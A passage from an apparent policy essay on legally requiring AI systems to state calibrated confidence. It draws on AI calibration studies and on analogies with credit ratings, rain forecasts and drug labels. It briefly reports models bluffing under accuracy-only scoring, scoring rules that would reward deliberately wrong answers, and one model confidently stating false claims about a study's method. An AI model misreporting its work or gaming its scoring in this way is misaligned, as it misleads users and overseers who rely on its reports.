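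Penalizing wrong answers changes this. Suppose a wrong answer loses L points and "I don't know" scores zero. A guess with a chance p of being right scores p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make guessing worthwhile only above a threshold t, the examiner sets L = t/(1 − t), which is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. With a 3-point penalty, the guessing model's 32 expected errors subtract 96 points, leaving a total of −28, while the model that answers "I don't know" still scores 60.

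In a later *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors. They also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers conflict. Errors fell, but so did accuracy, so a developer who chose by accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. They propose stating the marking scheme in the question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when it is not.

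Three of the 2025 paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, and a developer benefits from attributing the problem to tests the whole industry uses, but the arithmetic holds regardless. It also gives legislators some influence over the problem, because a legal duty to report confidence would add a measure that penalizes bluffing.

### Rewarding honest confidence in training

An "I don't know" only tells the user that the model fell below some threshold. Damani and colleagues trained a model to state a probability, by a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). For each practice question the model writes its reasoning, an answer and a confidence q. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

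reward = c − (q − c)²

The second term is the Brier score for that answer. A model has no incentive to give hopeless answers with 0% confidence, even though doing so would keep the Brier score perfect. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states a confidence q, the expected reward is p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)], which simplifies to p² − (q − p)². The best q is therefore p, which makes the expected reward p², and this is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

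Some scoring rules don't work here because they can score a deliberately wrong answer above an honest one. With the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome in place of the Brier term, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being correct scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores exactly zero.

RLCR worked well on the kind of questions used in training. On questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, the seven-billion-parameter model had a calibration error of 0.37 after ordinary training for right answers and 0.03 after RLCR. Accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0% after ordinary training and 62.1% after RLCR. On unfamiliar sets of questions, the error was 0.21 after RLCR, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.40 before either. The improvement partly carried over, but a court would not call a system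 calibrated if its figures were off by 21 percentage points.

Only a provider can retrain a closed model, and a result on a small open model does not show how well the method would work on the largest models. Researchers have begun to extend the idea to longer texts. Meyer and colleagues, for example, describe LoVeC, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model to attach a confidence score to each statement it writes.

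### How well recent models do

ffrench-Constant and colleagues published the broadest recent comparison in July 2026. They put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each, and asked for a probability with every answer. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic and recall of particular words in well-known books. The last group was about facts the models had no way of knowing, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

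Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model from the same generation, had the worst, 0.367. Someone who picked one of the four options at random and always said "25%" would have scored 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Flash-Lite did badly mostly because it was overconfident about the puzzles and the books. The stronger models usually gave a sensible 25% on the unknowable questions, although they guessed right more often than that.

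One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105, about the same as the best models. The volunteer got only 70.5% of the questions right, though, compared with 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If each had always stated their average accuracy as their confidence, Gemini would have scored 0.143 and the volunteer 0.208. Gemini's stated confidence therefore removed 28% of the uncertainty about its answers, and the volunteer's removed about 50%, close to the 47% that the National Weather Service achieved for rain. The volunteer was better than Gemini at telling which answers to doubt, but one person's results should not carry much weight.

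Results on mathematical proofs were more mixed. In a test of filling gaps in proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports calibration errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.27 for Gemini 3, which was the second-best model at the task. At the highest level of confidence, GPT-5.2's error was 0.008. That level matters more than the average to a deployer deciding which outputs to accept without a check.

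Forecasting offers the cleanest evidence, because events settle who was right and no model can have seen the answers in training. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest run by the forecasting platform Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 their lead had been 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from a separate benchmark, which compares AI models with people who have exceptional forecasting records.

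These contests reward calibration and resolution together, so they do not measure calibration alone, but a team with wildly exaggerated probabilities could hardly have matched its opponents. The bots are also more than language models. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most winners combine several forecasts, recalibrate the result and cap extreme probabilities. A law should therefore require tests of the whole system the user deals with, including any such corrections, and let the provider choose which corrections to use.

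All these figures depend on how the tester measures. Kim and Kang compared stated confidence with token probabilities for the same answers. Changing only the text in front of the answer shifted the difference between the two methods' calibration errors by 0.287 on average, almost as much as the difference itself (0.304). In 8 of 20 combinations, it reversed which method looked better. Marking errors also affect the results. Meyer and colleagues' automatic marker rejected "Hazell" where the official answer was "James Hazell". Correcting such mistakes raised measured accuracy by three to five percentage points, and each uncorrected one would have looked like overconfidence. A statute that set a maximum calibration error without fixing the procedure would let each provider pick the procedure that made its product look best.

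### Long answers and multi-step tasks

A long answer contains many claims, and a single confidence figure for all of them is either vague or alarming. If an answer makes 20 independent claims that are each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A reader would learn more from a figure for each claim.

Meyer and colleagues tried this on a small scale. They had DeepSeek Flash write five biographical claims about each of 20 people and give a confidence for every claim. Wikipedia supported 83 of the 100 claims, contradicted five and did not settle the other 12. Average confidence was 92% for the supported claims and 83% for the contradicted ones. It was lower for the contradicted claims, as it should be, but still too high to alert a reader to them. Checking the claims was also difficult. A second AI model marked 20 of them as contradicted, but the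 researchers overturned 15 of those verdicts after reading the evidence.

Multi-step tasks add another difficulty, because a model that works through files with software tools, known as an agent, can go wrong at any step and carry the error forward. Sánchez built a set of invented financial documents and 41 tasks that required between two and five linked look-ups. Each agent did the tasks three times with only the relevant files and three times with the whole collection. In the harder version, agents got at least 92% of the two-step tasks right, but only 38% to 71% of the five-step tasks. Stated confidence did not fall to match. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5:

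| Model | Files supplied | Answers in band | Average stated confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 90–100% band | Relevant only | 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 90–100% band | All | 118 | 98.4% | 81.4% |
| Fable 5, 90–100% band | Relevant only | 97 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Fable 5, 90–100% band | All | 81 | 93.5% | 88.9% |
| Fable 5, 80–89% band | Relevant only | 20 | 86.2% | 65.0% |
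| Fable 5, 80–89% band | All | 26 | 85.4% | 65.4% |

When GPT-5.6 Sol had only the relevant files, it put all 123 of its answers in the top confidence band, so readers could get almost no help from its stated confidence in finding the 21 wrong ones. With that record, stating 98.5% for every answer would give a Brier score of 0.166, which is worse than the 0.142 from always stating 82.9%, the share of answers that were right. Fable 5 did much better in the top band, but its answers in the next band down were right about 20 percentage points less often than it stated.

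The same two models also took an easier test, reading values off charts. GPT-5.6 Sol's average stated confidence was 97.9%, and it was right 97.1% of the time. On the harder test, its stated confidence was almost the same, but its accuracy was 14 points lower. A provider could truthfully advertise near-perfect calibration on charts to a bank that planned to use the model on contracts.

Sánchez's figures come from few tasks and a marking program that rejected some right answers because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Across all six companies' models, 72% of the answers marked wrong came with a confidence of 80% or more. A provisional re-marking lowered that share to about 50%, so marking errors explain some of the apparent overconfidence, but much of it remains.

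Sánchez also reports that Fable 5, while helping to write the paper, produced a reply that contained accurate tables of results and three false statements about how the study worked, all in the same assured tone. A single confidence figure for the whole reply would not have distinguished the tables from the false statements.

### Tasks for which a provider could comply now

A mandate is most feasible where a system chooses from a fixed list of outcomes and the correct answer soon becomes known in a large number of cases. Sepsis alerts, hospital readmissions and loan defaults are examples, though a loan can take years to go bad. The provider or the deployer can compare past confidence figures with outcomes and adjust the figures to match, or use conformal prediction to give a short list of likely outcomes. The law would have to require a new comparison whenever the software is used on a different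 population or the provider changes the model. A mandate is also feasible for forecasts of public events, since the leading bots already perform about as well as professionals.

Short factual questions are a harder case. The best models could probably meet a reasonable standard on a defined subject, such as tax rules or drug interactions, when tested on questions that users really ask. Many cheaper models would fail without correction. Relabelling could bring them up to the standard, but the resulting figures might be of little use in judging any particular answer. No set of test questions can represent everything people ask a general chatbot, and the evidence from unfamiliar questions suggests that good calibration in one area does not reliably predict good calibration in another.

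No published result comes close to supporting a duty to give one calibrated figure for an entire report, legal brief or piece of work by an agent. A drafter could limit the duty to particular kinds of claim, such as amounts, dates and citations, which a checker can mark right or wrong. Sánchez prefers to drop the percentage and require what he calls a receipt, a record of which passage in which document supports each claim. A receipt doesn't show how likely a claim is to be true, but the person who has to sign the report can check the receipt first.

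## Define the event that the number refers to

To check a confidence figure of 90%, people need to know what would count as being right. A law that requires such figures therefore has to define the event by specifying what must turn out to be true, who decides whether it did, and when. The US National Weather Service has such a definition for rain. Rating agencies have issued letter grades for more than a century without a definition that holds for everything they grade. Congress tried to supply one in 2010, with limited success.

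### Ratings that rank and ratings that predict

An ordinal scale only ranks borrowers, so AA borrowers should default less often than A borrowers, but by no particular margin. A cardinal scale attaches a quantity to each grade, such as a 0.5% chance of default within five years. Suppose three grades had default rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5% in one decade and 1%, 10% and 50% in the next. The grades ranked borrowers correctly in both decades, but any fixed default rate attached to a grade would have been badly wrong in at least one of them.

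Moody's has described its grades in both ways. Hau, Langfield and Marques-Ibanez (2013), in *Bank ratings*, quote a 1999 document in which the agency named "stable expected default rates" as one of its goals, and a 2006 document in which it called its ratings "ordinal measures". They found similar contradictions at other agencies. Moody's also uses ordinal language in its guide *Rating Symbols and Definitions*, where it describes ratings as opinions of "relative credit risks".

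Hau and colleagues judged the agencies by the ordinal standard, because a cardinal rating of a bank would require the agency to foresee banking crises. That seems fair, but many ratings failed even this easier test. The researchers compared the order of 38,753 ratings of 369 banks from 1990 to 2011 with the order of the banks' default risk two years later, as estimated by a model that uses share prices. Grades above BBB+ carried no information about that risk, and an AAA bank was as likely to get into distress as an A bank.

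The agencies' own published checks also focus on ranking. S&P Global reports a Gini ratio, which measures how well its grades order borrowers by risk. For US companies, the ratio was 86.2% in 2024, against a long-run average of 80.7%. KBRA, a rating agency founded in 2010, describes its default rates for 2011 to 2025 as "directionally consistent" with what its grades imply. These results would barely change if every grade's default rate doubled, so they are evidence of resolution only, like the default tables that agencies must publish.

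### Default or expected loss

The agencies also differ on what their grades measure. In an older guide, Moody's said that its long-term ratings "are intended to be measures of expected loss", which is the chance of default multiplied by the share of their money that investors would then lose. S&P Global Ratings defines the rating of a security as an assessment of default risk that "may incorporate" how much creditors would eventually recover.

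Suppose bond X has a 2% chance of default and would lose a quarter of its value in default, while bond Y has a 1% chance and would lose half. The expected loss is 0.5% for both, so an agency that rates expected loss should give them the same grade. An agency that rates the chance of default should grade Y higher. An auditor who counted only defaults could mark down the first agency because bonds with the same grade defaulted at different rates, even though its grades correctly reflected expected loss.

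### One letter, several default rates

In 2011 the president of S&P told the House of Representatives that the agency had "always had one scale" for all types of debt. In *Credit ratings across asset classes* (2017), Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Hund tested whether ratings were comparable across types of debt, using Moody's ratings from 1980 to 2010. The accuracy ratio covers all grades and measures how well they order bonds by risk; higher values are better. The summary in the Review of Finance, which published the study, gives these results for A-rated bonds:

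| Type of bond | A-rated bonds that defaulted | Accuracy ratio, all grades |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 0.51% | 0.40 |
| Municipalities | 0% | 0.44 |
| National governments | 0% | 0.36 |
| Financial firms | 4.13% | 0.30 |
| Structured securities | 26.97% | 0.16 |

Structured securities are claims on pools of loans, such as mortgages, that a bank has divided into slices of different risk. Those rated A defaulted more than 50 times as often as companies with the same grade. The municipal figure comes from a sample. The gaps existed before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2010, but the crisis widened them. The study attributes them partly to the agencies' incentives to inflate some ratings. But Moody's had never tied the letter A to a default rate, so investors had no threshold above which they could call the rating false.

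Anyone who assumed that a rating meant the same risk for every type of security could lose heavily. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* describes a simulation from the same study, in which a bank estimated the risk of its structured securities from the default record of companies with the same ratings. The bank's losses averaged 99% of its capital. The same assumption can also overstate risk. Bond Case Briefs' *Muni Default History Poses a Ratings Riddle* (2015) points out that BBB municipal bonds have historically defaulted less often than AAA corporate bonds.

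### What Congress and the SEC required

Section 938 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform of 2010, was meant to give each rating symbol a steady meaning. Under *15 U.S.C. § 78o–8*, every registered agency must keep written policies that cover the probability of default, define and disclose what each symbol means, and apply each symbol consistently to all the types of security for which the agency uses it. An agency may still use different symbols for different types. The SEC's *Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2014) turned the section into a rule that took effect on 15 June 2015.

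The same package created a form that an agency must publish with each rating. Dodd-Frank requires the form to include the main assumptions, the limits of the data, the past performance of the rating, and information on the expected probability of default and the expected loss. Congress asked for something close to a number, but it kept the letter as the rating and did not require the letter to correspond to any number. The agencies' definitions of the letters remain relative. Moody's guide lists "idealized" default probabilities, but it presents them as benchmark parameters for its models.

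The SEC took three years to bring its first case under the symbol rule. The SEC (2018) said that Moody's had rated 26 "combo notes", which bundle several securities into one, inconsistently with its use of the same symbols elsewhere. The notes had a face value of about $2 billion, and Moody's paid $1.25 million without admitting or denying the charge. The case shows that a regulator can enforce consistent use of a symbol without deciding whether any rating was too high, but not that the default rates behind the letters have converged.

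Such convergence would be hard to see in the agencies' long-run figures. S&P Global reports a five-year default rate of 0.34% for AAA companies and 3.49% for AAA structured securities, but these averages include many ratings that predate the rule. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Hund expected that rules requiring comparable performance would prove difficult. One reason is that the law did not specify how to measure whether ratings are "consistent".

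In *A Real Fix for Credit Ratings*, Rutledge and Litan (2014) proposed a public numerical scale for structured securities, which had a precedent at Moody's. From the 1980s until 1999, the agency's analysts graded many of these securities by how much, on average, expected losses would reduce an investor's yield. The top grade, Aaa, corresponded to 0.06 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), and Baa2, a middling grade, to 27. An investor who calculated a reduction of 50 basis points for a Baa2 security could conclude that the grade was too generous. Moody's originally gave the scale to investors, but by 1995 it was in practice a company secret, and the agency retired it after 2000. Rutledge had a commercial interest in the reform because her firm had applied to become a registered rating agency. The proposal would still have given outsiders a figure to test each letter grade against,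 which the symbol rule did not.

### Rain has a definition, and people misread it

The National Weather Service defines the probability of precipitation as the chance of a measurable amount, during a specified period, at any given point in the forecast area. *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) gives 0.01 inch, about a quarter of a millimetre, as a typical minimum. Without a minimum, people could argue over whether a few drops counted as rain. The forecast also needs a period, because otherwise almost every forecast of rain would eventually come true.

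The words "at any given point" matter just as much. If a shower is certain to cross a county and wet 30% of it, but nobody knows which 30%, the chance of rain is 30% at any one address and 100% somewhere in the county. Both figures are correct, so a forecaster who could choose between them afterward could always claim to have been right. If the point is fixed in advance, a rain gauge there shows within a day whether it rained.

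Meteorologists have not agreed on what a probability of rain means in principle. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite three definitions, one of them based on betting odds. But forecasters check all three the same way, by counting how often it rained on the days given that probability. A legislator can likewise specify what to count without settling what probability means.

Many readers misunderstand which event a probability refers to. In the autumn of 2002, Gigerenzer and colleagues asked 750 people in five cities what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" meant, and offered three answers: rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, or rain on 30% of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists intend the last. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose it, but only between a fifth and a third of people in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens did. The most common answer in all four European cities was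 "30% of the time", which would make some rain certain. A few people in New York and Berlin, explaining the forecast in their own words, said it meant that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain.

People who had lived with such forecasts for more of their lives chose the right answer only slightly more often (a correlation of 0.2). Official explanations sometimes added to the confusion. The Dutch weather service's website described a chance of 30% to 70% as both "possible" and "in some places", which mixed up how likely rain was with how widely it would fall. Even a social scientist at the National Weather Service who studied how the public reads forecasts told Connecticut Public (2014) that she was unsure how to interpret a 20% chance of rain. Begley reports in *20% chance of rain, 100% chance of innumeracy* that, after a later study with 450 students, the psychologist Susan Joslyn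 estimated that about half of people understand the phrase.

Misreading the event made little difference to one everyday decision. People who chose the meteorologists' meaning said they would take an umbrella on an hour's errand if the chance of rain was at least 55.9% on average, compared with 53.5% for those who chose "time" and 50.6% for those who chose "region". The same confusion could matter more when the stakes are higher, such as when someone is deciding whether to rely on legal advice.

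### What "common" counts on a European drug label

Gigerenzer and colleagues also describe a psychiatrist who told patients that they had a 30–50% chance of developing a sexual problem on Prozac, an antidepressant. Many of them thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. The psychiatrist meant that three to five of every ten patients would develop a problem, and patients seemed less anxious once they heard the risk explained that way.

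European labels settle this point by counting patients. The standard bands are:

| Band | Patients who have the reaction |
|---|---|
| Very common | At least 1 in 10 |
| Common | At least 1 in 100, but fewer than 1 in 10 |
| Uncommon | At least 1 in 1,000, but fewer than 1 in 100 |
| Rare | At least 1 in 10,000, but fewer than 1 in 1,000 |
| Very rare | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 |

Manufacturers may also write "not known" when the data do not support an estimate.

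A drug label's frequency band is based on everyone who had the reaction while taking the drug, including people who would have had it anyway. If 12% of patients on a drug and 9% of those on a placebo had headaches, the label would list headache as "very common", although the drug accounted for only about three of those 12 percentage points. A patient may misread the band as the chance that the drug will cause the reaction. The band also doesn't specify a time period, so "common" may be based on a trial of 12 weeks or of two years.

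These bands can be checked, because an auditor can count patients. Whether patients and doctors understand the words is a separate matter.

### Is this judgment still good law?

Suppose a lawyer asks an AI research assistant whether a 1998 judgment is still good law, meaning that no later court or statute has overturned it on the relevant point. The assistant answers yes, cites four later cases and adds "confidence: 90%". That figure could refer to at least four events.

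| Event | Who decides | When | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is right | A court, if the point ever comes before one | Often years later, or never | Nothing the lawyer asked about |
| Every citation is real | A program with access to court records | Within seconds | Whether the cases support the answer |
| An expert would agree | Lawyers who research the question themselves | Days or weeks later | Mistakes that experts share |
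| The user's task succeeds | The judge or the client | Months later | Whether the answer had anything to do with it |

The choice of event can change the number greatly. For example, out of 100 AI answers to lawyers' questions, 97 might contain only real citations, experts might agree with 85, and the lawyer might win the argument in 60. A provider could print 97%, 85% or 60% on every answer, and each figure would be calibrated for its own event. If the law only required providers to "state your confidence", they would have a good commercial reason to choose the figure for real citations.

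The assistant hardly needs to give a probability for citations, because it can look up each case before it displays the answer. A law could require that check instead. The lawyer's success in court is also a poor event for the number to refer to, because it depends on the opponent, the judge and the rest of the case as well as the assistant's answer. A lawyer can even win with a wrong citation that nobody noticed.

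The lawyer wants to know whether the answer is correct, but courts will rule on too few of these questions for a backtest. Agreement with experts is a workable substitute, provided that the rule specifies the experts. Suppose 80% of qualified lawyers would agree with the assistant that the judgment still stands. The chance that one lawyer picked at random agrees is then 80%, and the chance that at least two out of three agree is 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90%. Changing the size of the panel moves the correct figure by about ten percentage points, even though the law and the assistant are the same.

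A usable definition might read: "the chance that at least two of three qualified lawyers, researching the question without seeing the system's answer, would conclude that the judgment was good law on the stated point, in the stated jurisdiction, on the date of the answer". The definition has to name the point because a later court may overturn one part of a judgment and leave the rest. The date protects the provider if a court overturns the judgment a week later. Panels would need to check only a random sample of answers to test calibration.

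The rule must also cover cases that the deciders can't settle. In Meyer and colleagues' test of biographical claims, 12 of the 100 claims could not be confirmed or refuted from Wikipedia. The share of claims that were right is 94% if a tester drops those 12 and 83% if the tester counts them as wrong. A system that had stated 90% confidence in each claim would look slightly underconfident by the first method and overconfident by the second.

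### Ten claims at 95%

If an assistant's answer contains ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. For 20 such claims, it is about 36%. To have a 95% chance that all ten are true, each claim would need about a 99.5% chance of being true.

Errors in a legal answer are often not independent, because one misread judgment can spoil several claims. The figures for the separate claims set only outer limits:

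- If the errors always occur together, the answer is free of errors 95% of the time.
- If no two errors ever occur in the same answer, each claim spoils a different 5% of answers, and only 50% are free of errors.

The average number of false claims is the same in both cases, half a claim per answer. A provider therefore can't derive the figure for the whole answer from the figures for its parts, and has to measure it by checking whole answers.

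The definition must also specify whether "right" means that every claim is correct or only the conclusion. An assistant asked whether a 1998 judgment still stands may give the wrong year for a case it cites and still reach the right conclusion. It may also get nine background claims right but miss the later decision that overturned the judgment. A lawyer deciding whether to rely on the judgment needs a figure for the conclusion, while one who plans to paste the whole answer into a brief needs one that covers every claim. A law could require providers to give both figures, labeled separately.

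### Outputs with no checkable event

Some outputs can be good or bad but involve no event that anyone could check, however carefully a legislator drafts the rule. Examples are a suggested opening paragraph for a brief and a recommendation to settle "because it is the fairer course". A panel could vote on either, but the confidence figure would then be a prediction of the panel's taste.

Some statements look like ordinary forecasts but can be checked only if the user makes a particular choice. If a client is told "You have a 70% chance of winning if you appeal" and doesn't appeal, there will be no outcome to compare with the figure. A provider could check such figures only for clients who appealed, and they probably had stronger cases than those who didn't. Good calibration among clients who appealed would therefore be weak evidence of good calibration for the rest.

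Until a court rules on how a new statute applies, an assistant's answer can't be right or wrong, but the assistant can forecast how a named court will rule by a given date. Without the court and the date, a figure such as 80% is only the system's rating of how persuasive an argument is.

Other outputs contain checkable parts, such as the dates and amounts in a contract summary, and a law can limit the confidence figure to those. For the rest, European drug labels offer a useful precedent, because they let a manufacturer enter "not known" when it has no estimate. AI providers need the same option, or a duty to state a number with every output would force them to invent some.

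## Guard against understated risk

Even when a law defines the event precisely, a seller can understate the chance that things will go wrong. Credit ratings are the costliest example. In 2007 and 2008, Moody's downgraded 36,346 slices of structured securities, nearly a third of which had held its top grade. According to *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010), the average downgrade in the first nine months of 2008 was 5.6 notches (a notch is one step on the scale, such as from A2 to A3), compared with 2.2 for corporate bonds.

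There are two main explanations for why credit rating agencies understated risk, and both may be right. The agencies earned more by giving high grades, and their models contained honest mistakes. A rule has to address both, because removing the financial motive would leave the mistakes in place.

### The issuer pays and chooses the agency

Investors used to pay for ratings, but agencies began charging issuers in the early 1970s. Becker and Milbourn (2011) note in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that the change coincided with the arrival of cheap photocopying, which let investors share ratings without paying. In 2008, S&P charged companies up to 4.25 basis points on most bond issues, or $425,000 on $1 billion. Moody's earned 44% of its 2006 revenue from rating structured securities and 32% from rating corporate bonds, according to *The Economics of Structured Finance*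 (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008).

The investment bank that assembled a structured security also chose which agency would rate it. Griffin and Tang (2009) describe the usual procedure in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* The bank could run the agency's rating software itself, so it often knew the likely result before asking for a rating. It then discussed the assumptions with the agency's analysts. If they couldn't agree, the bank paid a small fee to end the contract and could take the deal to another agency. Investors did not learn of the failed attempt.

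Analysts knew that being strict could lose their agency business. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) quotes Eric Kolchinsky, a former team leader at Moody's, who told the official inquiry into the crisis that he had managed to refuse just one especially questionable deal. The banker went to another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2007 that Moody's share of commercial mortgage deals had fallen from 75% to 25% after it raised its standards, figures repeated in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*.

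### Cutting a pool to fit the grade

A structured security is divided into ranked slices called tranches. The junior tranche absorbs the first losses, and the senior tranche loses money only after losses have used up the junior one.

Coval, Jurek and Stafford explain the effect with two bonds. Each pays $1, or nothing if it defaults, which happens 10% of the time. A bank pools them and sells two $1 tranches. The junior tranche defaults if either bond does, and the senior tranche defaults only if both do. If the defaults are independent, both bonds default 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so the senior tranche, which is half the pool, is one-tenth as likely to default as either bond.

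Defaults are rarely independent, because a recession or a fall in house prices hits many borrowers at once. If each bond defaults with probability p and the correlation between the defaults is ρ, both default with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). With p at 10%, the results are:

| Correlation between defaults | Senior tranche fails | Junior tranche fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 19.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 18.1% |
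| 0.3 | 3.7% | 16.3% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The bonds and the pool's expected loss of 20 cents are the same in every row. But raising the correlation from zero to 0.1 nearly doubles the risk of the senior tranche. Agencies that had spent decades rating companies one at a time had never needed to estimate the correlation.

Tranching also magnifies errors in the estimated default probability. If the two bonds each default 20% of the time instead of 10%, the senior tranche's default risk rises from 1% to 4%, even with no correlation. With three bonds and three tranches, the top tranche's risk rises from 0.1% to 0.8%.

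Banks also pooled tranches and sliced them again. A security that holds a pool of debts and issues tranches against it is called a collateralized debt obligation (CDO), and a CDO made from tranches of other CDOs is a CDO-squared. Suppose a bank pools two of the junior tranches above, each with a 19% chance of failing. If the two are independent, the new senior tranche has a 3.6% chance of failing, but that rises to 13% if the original bonds really default 20% of the time.

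Coval and colleagues repeated the exercise at a realistic scale, with 40 simulated pools of 100 bonds each. The correct grade for the bonds was BB+, just below investment grade, yet the top 88% of each pool earned AAA. When the correlation was 0.4 instead of the assumed 0.2, the correct grade for that tranche fell to A+. A middle tranche of the CDO-squared fell from AAA to B+, four grades below investment grade. When the bonds' default probability was 10% instead of 5%, the CDO-squared tranche lost half its expected payment, while the top tranche of the original pools lost about 0.01%. The first round of slicing made the grade sensitive to errors in the assumptions, and the second made the expected payment sensitive to them too.

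An issuer has no reason to leave a margin for such errors, because a larger AAA tranche sells for more. Griffin and Tang note that banks often structured CDOs right at the edge of a grade. Banks had access to the rating software, so they could also look for loans whose risk the model underestimated. Errors that would otherwise have been neutral would then understate risk.

### Larger AAA tranches than the model supported

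Griffin and Tang compared the AAA share of 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007 with the share supported by the rating agency's own model. Their later work identifies the agency as S&P. On average, the actual AAA tranche was larger by 12.1% of the CDO, and 84% of the agency's adjustments to the model's result were upward. The adjustments were largest for the deals that did worst in the model. In the lowest fifth, the model supported a 42.6% AAA share and the agency allowed 69.4%, while in the highest fifth the adjustment was close to zero.

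The agency also departed from its published standard for AAA. Of the AAA CDOs issued before April 2007, only 1.4% met the default probability required for AAA, and most met only the one required for AA. If the agency had made neither departure, the average AAA tranche would have been rated BBB, and the tranches would have been worth about $86 billion less in total.

An adjustment may be justified, since analysts may know things that a model leaves out. But the manager's experience, insurance and other protections did not explain these adjustments, and CDOs with larger adjustments had more downgrades later. In *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (2011), Griffin and Tang found that the agency's division that rated new CDOs made more favourable assumptions than the department that monitored them afterwards, which had different financial incentives. Griffin has a commercial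 interest in the subject because he owns firms that investigate financial fraud and consult on ratings (Griffin and Nickerson, 2020).

### Shopping and catering

Rating shopping means asking several agencies for a rating and publishing only the best one. It can inflate grades even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies each independently err by one notch, upward or downward with equal probability. An issuer who publishes only the highest rating gets a grade that is too high seven times out of eight. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, modelled this effect and found that it is larger for complex securities, because agencies disagree more about them.

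Rating catering means the agency itself relaxes its standards to win business. Shopping and catering should lead to different outcomes. If agencies are honest and issuers shop, a security with AAA from both Moody's and S&P has passed two real tests and should do better than one with a single AAA. Griffin and colleagues found the reverse in 2,790 CDOs. Investors accepted lower interest on AAA tranches with two ratings, but those tranches defaulted more often.

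Both agencies' assumptions were available for 716 of the CDOs. Their estimates of the correlation between defaults differed by 57% on average, and the differences in assumptions were large enough to change the size of the AAA tranche by 10.5%. Yet the published tranches usually matched. When Moody's model allowed 10% more AAA than S&P's, S&P raised its own figure by about 7%. When S&P's model allowed more, Moody's also raised its figure, but by half as much. These adjustments predicted later downgrades, which suggests that the stricter agency's original figure was right.

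Benmelech and Dlugosz found more support for shopping. They studied 30,499 tranches, mostly backed by mortgages and home loans. After allowing for year and type of security, AAA tranches with one rating were 13.8 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than those with two. The two studies are not directly comparable, because very few of the single-rated tranches in this one were CDOs, and its data end in January 2008, before most of the downgrades. Shopping for a single rating can't explain the whole collapse, since only about 6% of the tranches had just one. But shopping can also affect tranches with two ratings, because a bank can threaten to drop an agency, win better terms from both and publish both ratings.

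The pattern may have changed since. In a student thesis on CDOs issued after the crisis, Owlett (2016) found that single ratings had become more common and that CDOs with two ratings now had fewer downgrades. Owlett suspects that banks had begun to shop for ratings through informal conversations before requesting any.

### How much was honest error?

There is fairly strong evidence that the rating agencies made honest mistakes. Lenders had little history of lending to subprime borrowers, people with weak credit records, so nobody had good data on how such loans would default together in a downturn. S&P's model for CDOs of corporate debt assumed no correlation between companies in different industries. When an investment firm questioned Fitch in March 2007, Fitch said its mortgage model relied on steadily rising house prices and would "break down completely" if they fell slightly for an extended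 period. Moody's later admitted that a software bug had caused it to give AAA ratings to billions of dollars of securities.

Many people with money at stake believed the ratings. Citigroup and Merrill Lynch, which assembled CDOs of this kind, wrote off $34 billion and $26 billion on them. SEC staff examined more than two million emails from the rating agencies and found a few embarrassing ones, but no proof that S&P had lowered its standards to please issuers.

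Honest error can't easily explain why S&P's adjustments were mostly upward, or why they followed a competitor's assumptions. The most likely explanation is that the models were wrong to begin with and that an agency had little reason to look for a mistake that brought in business. A law that punished only deliberate understatement of risk would miss much of this, which is one reason to test statements against outcomes, whatever the seller believed.

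### More competition, worse ratings

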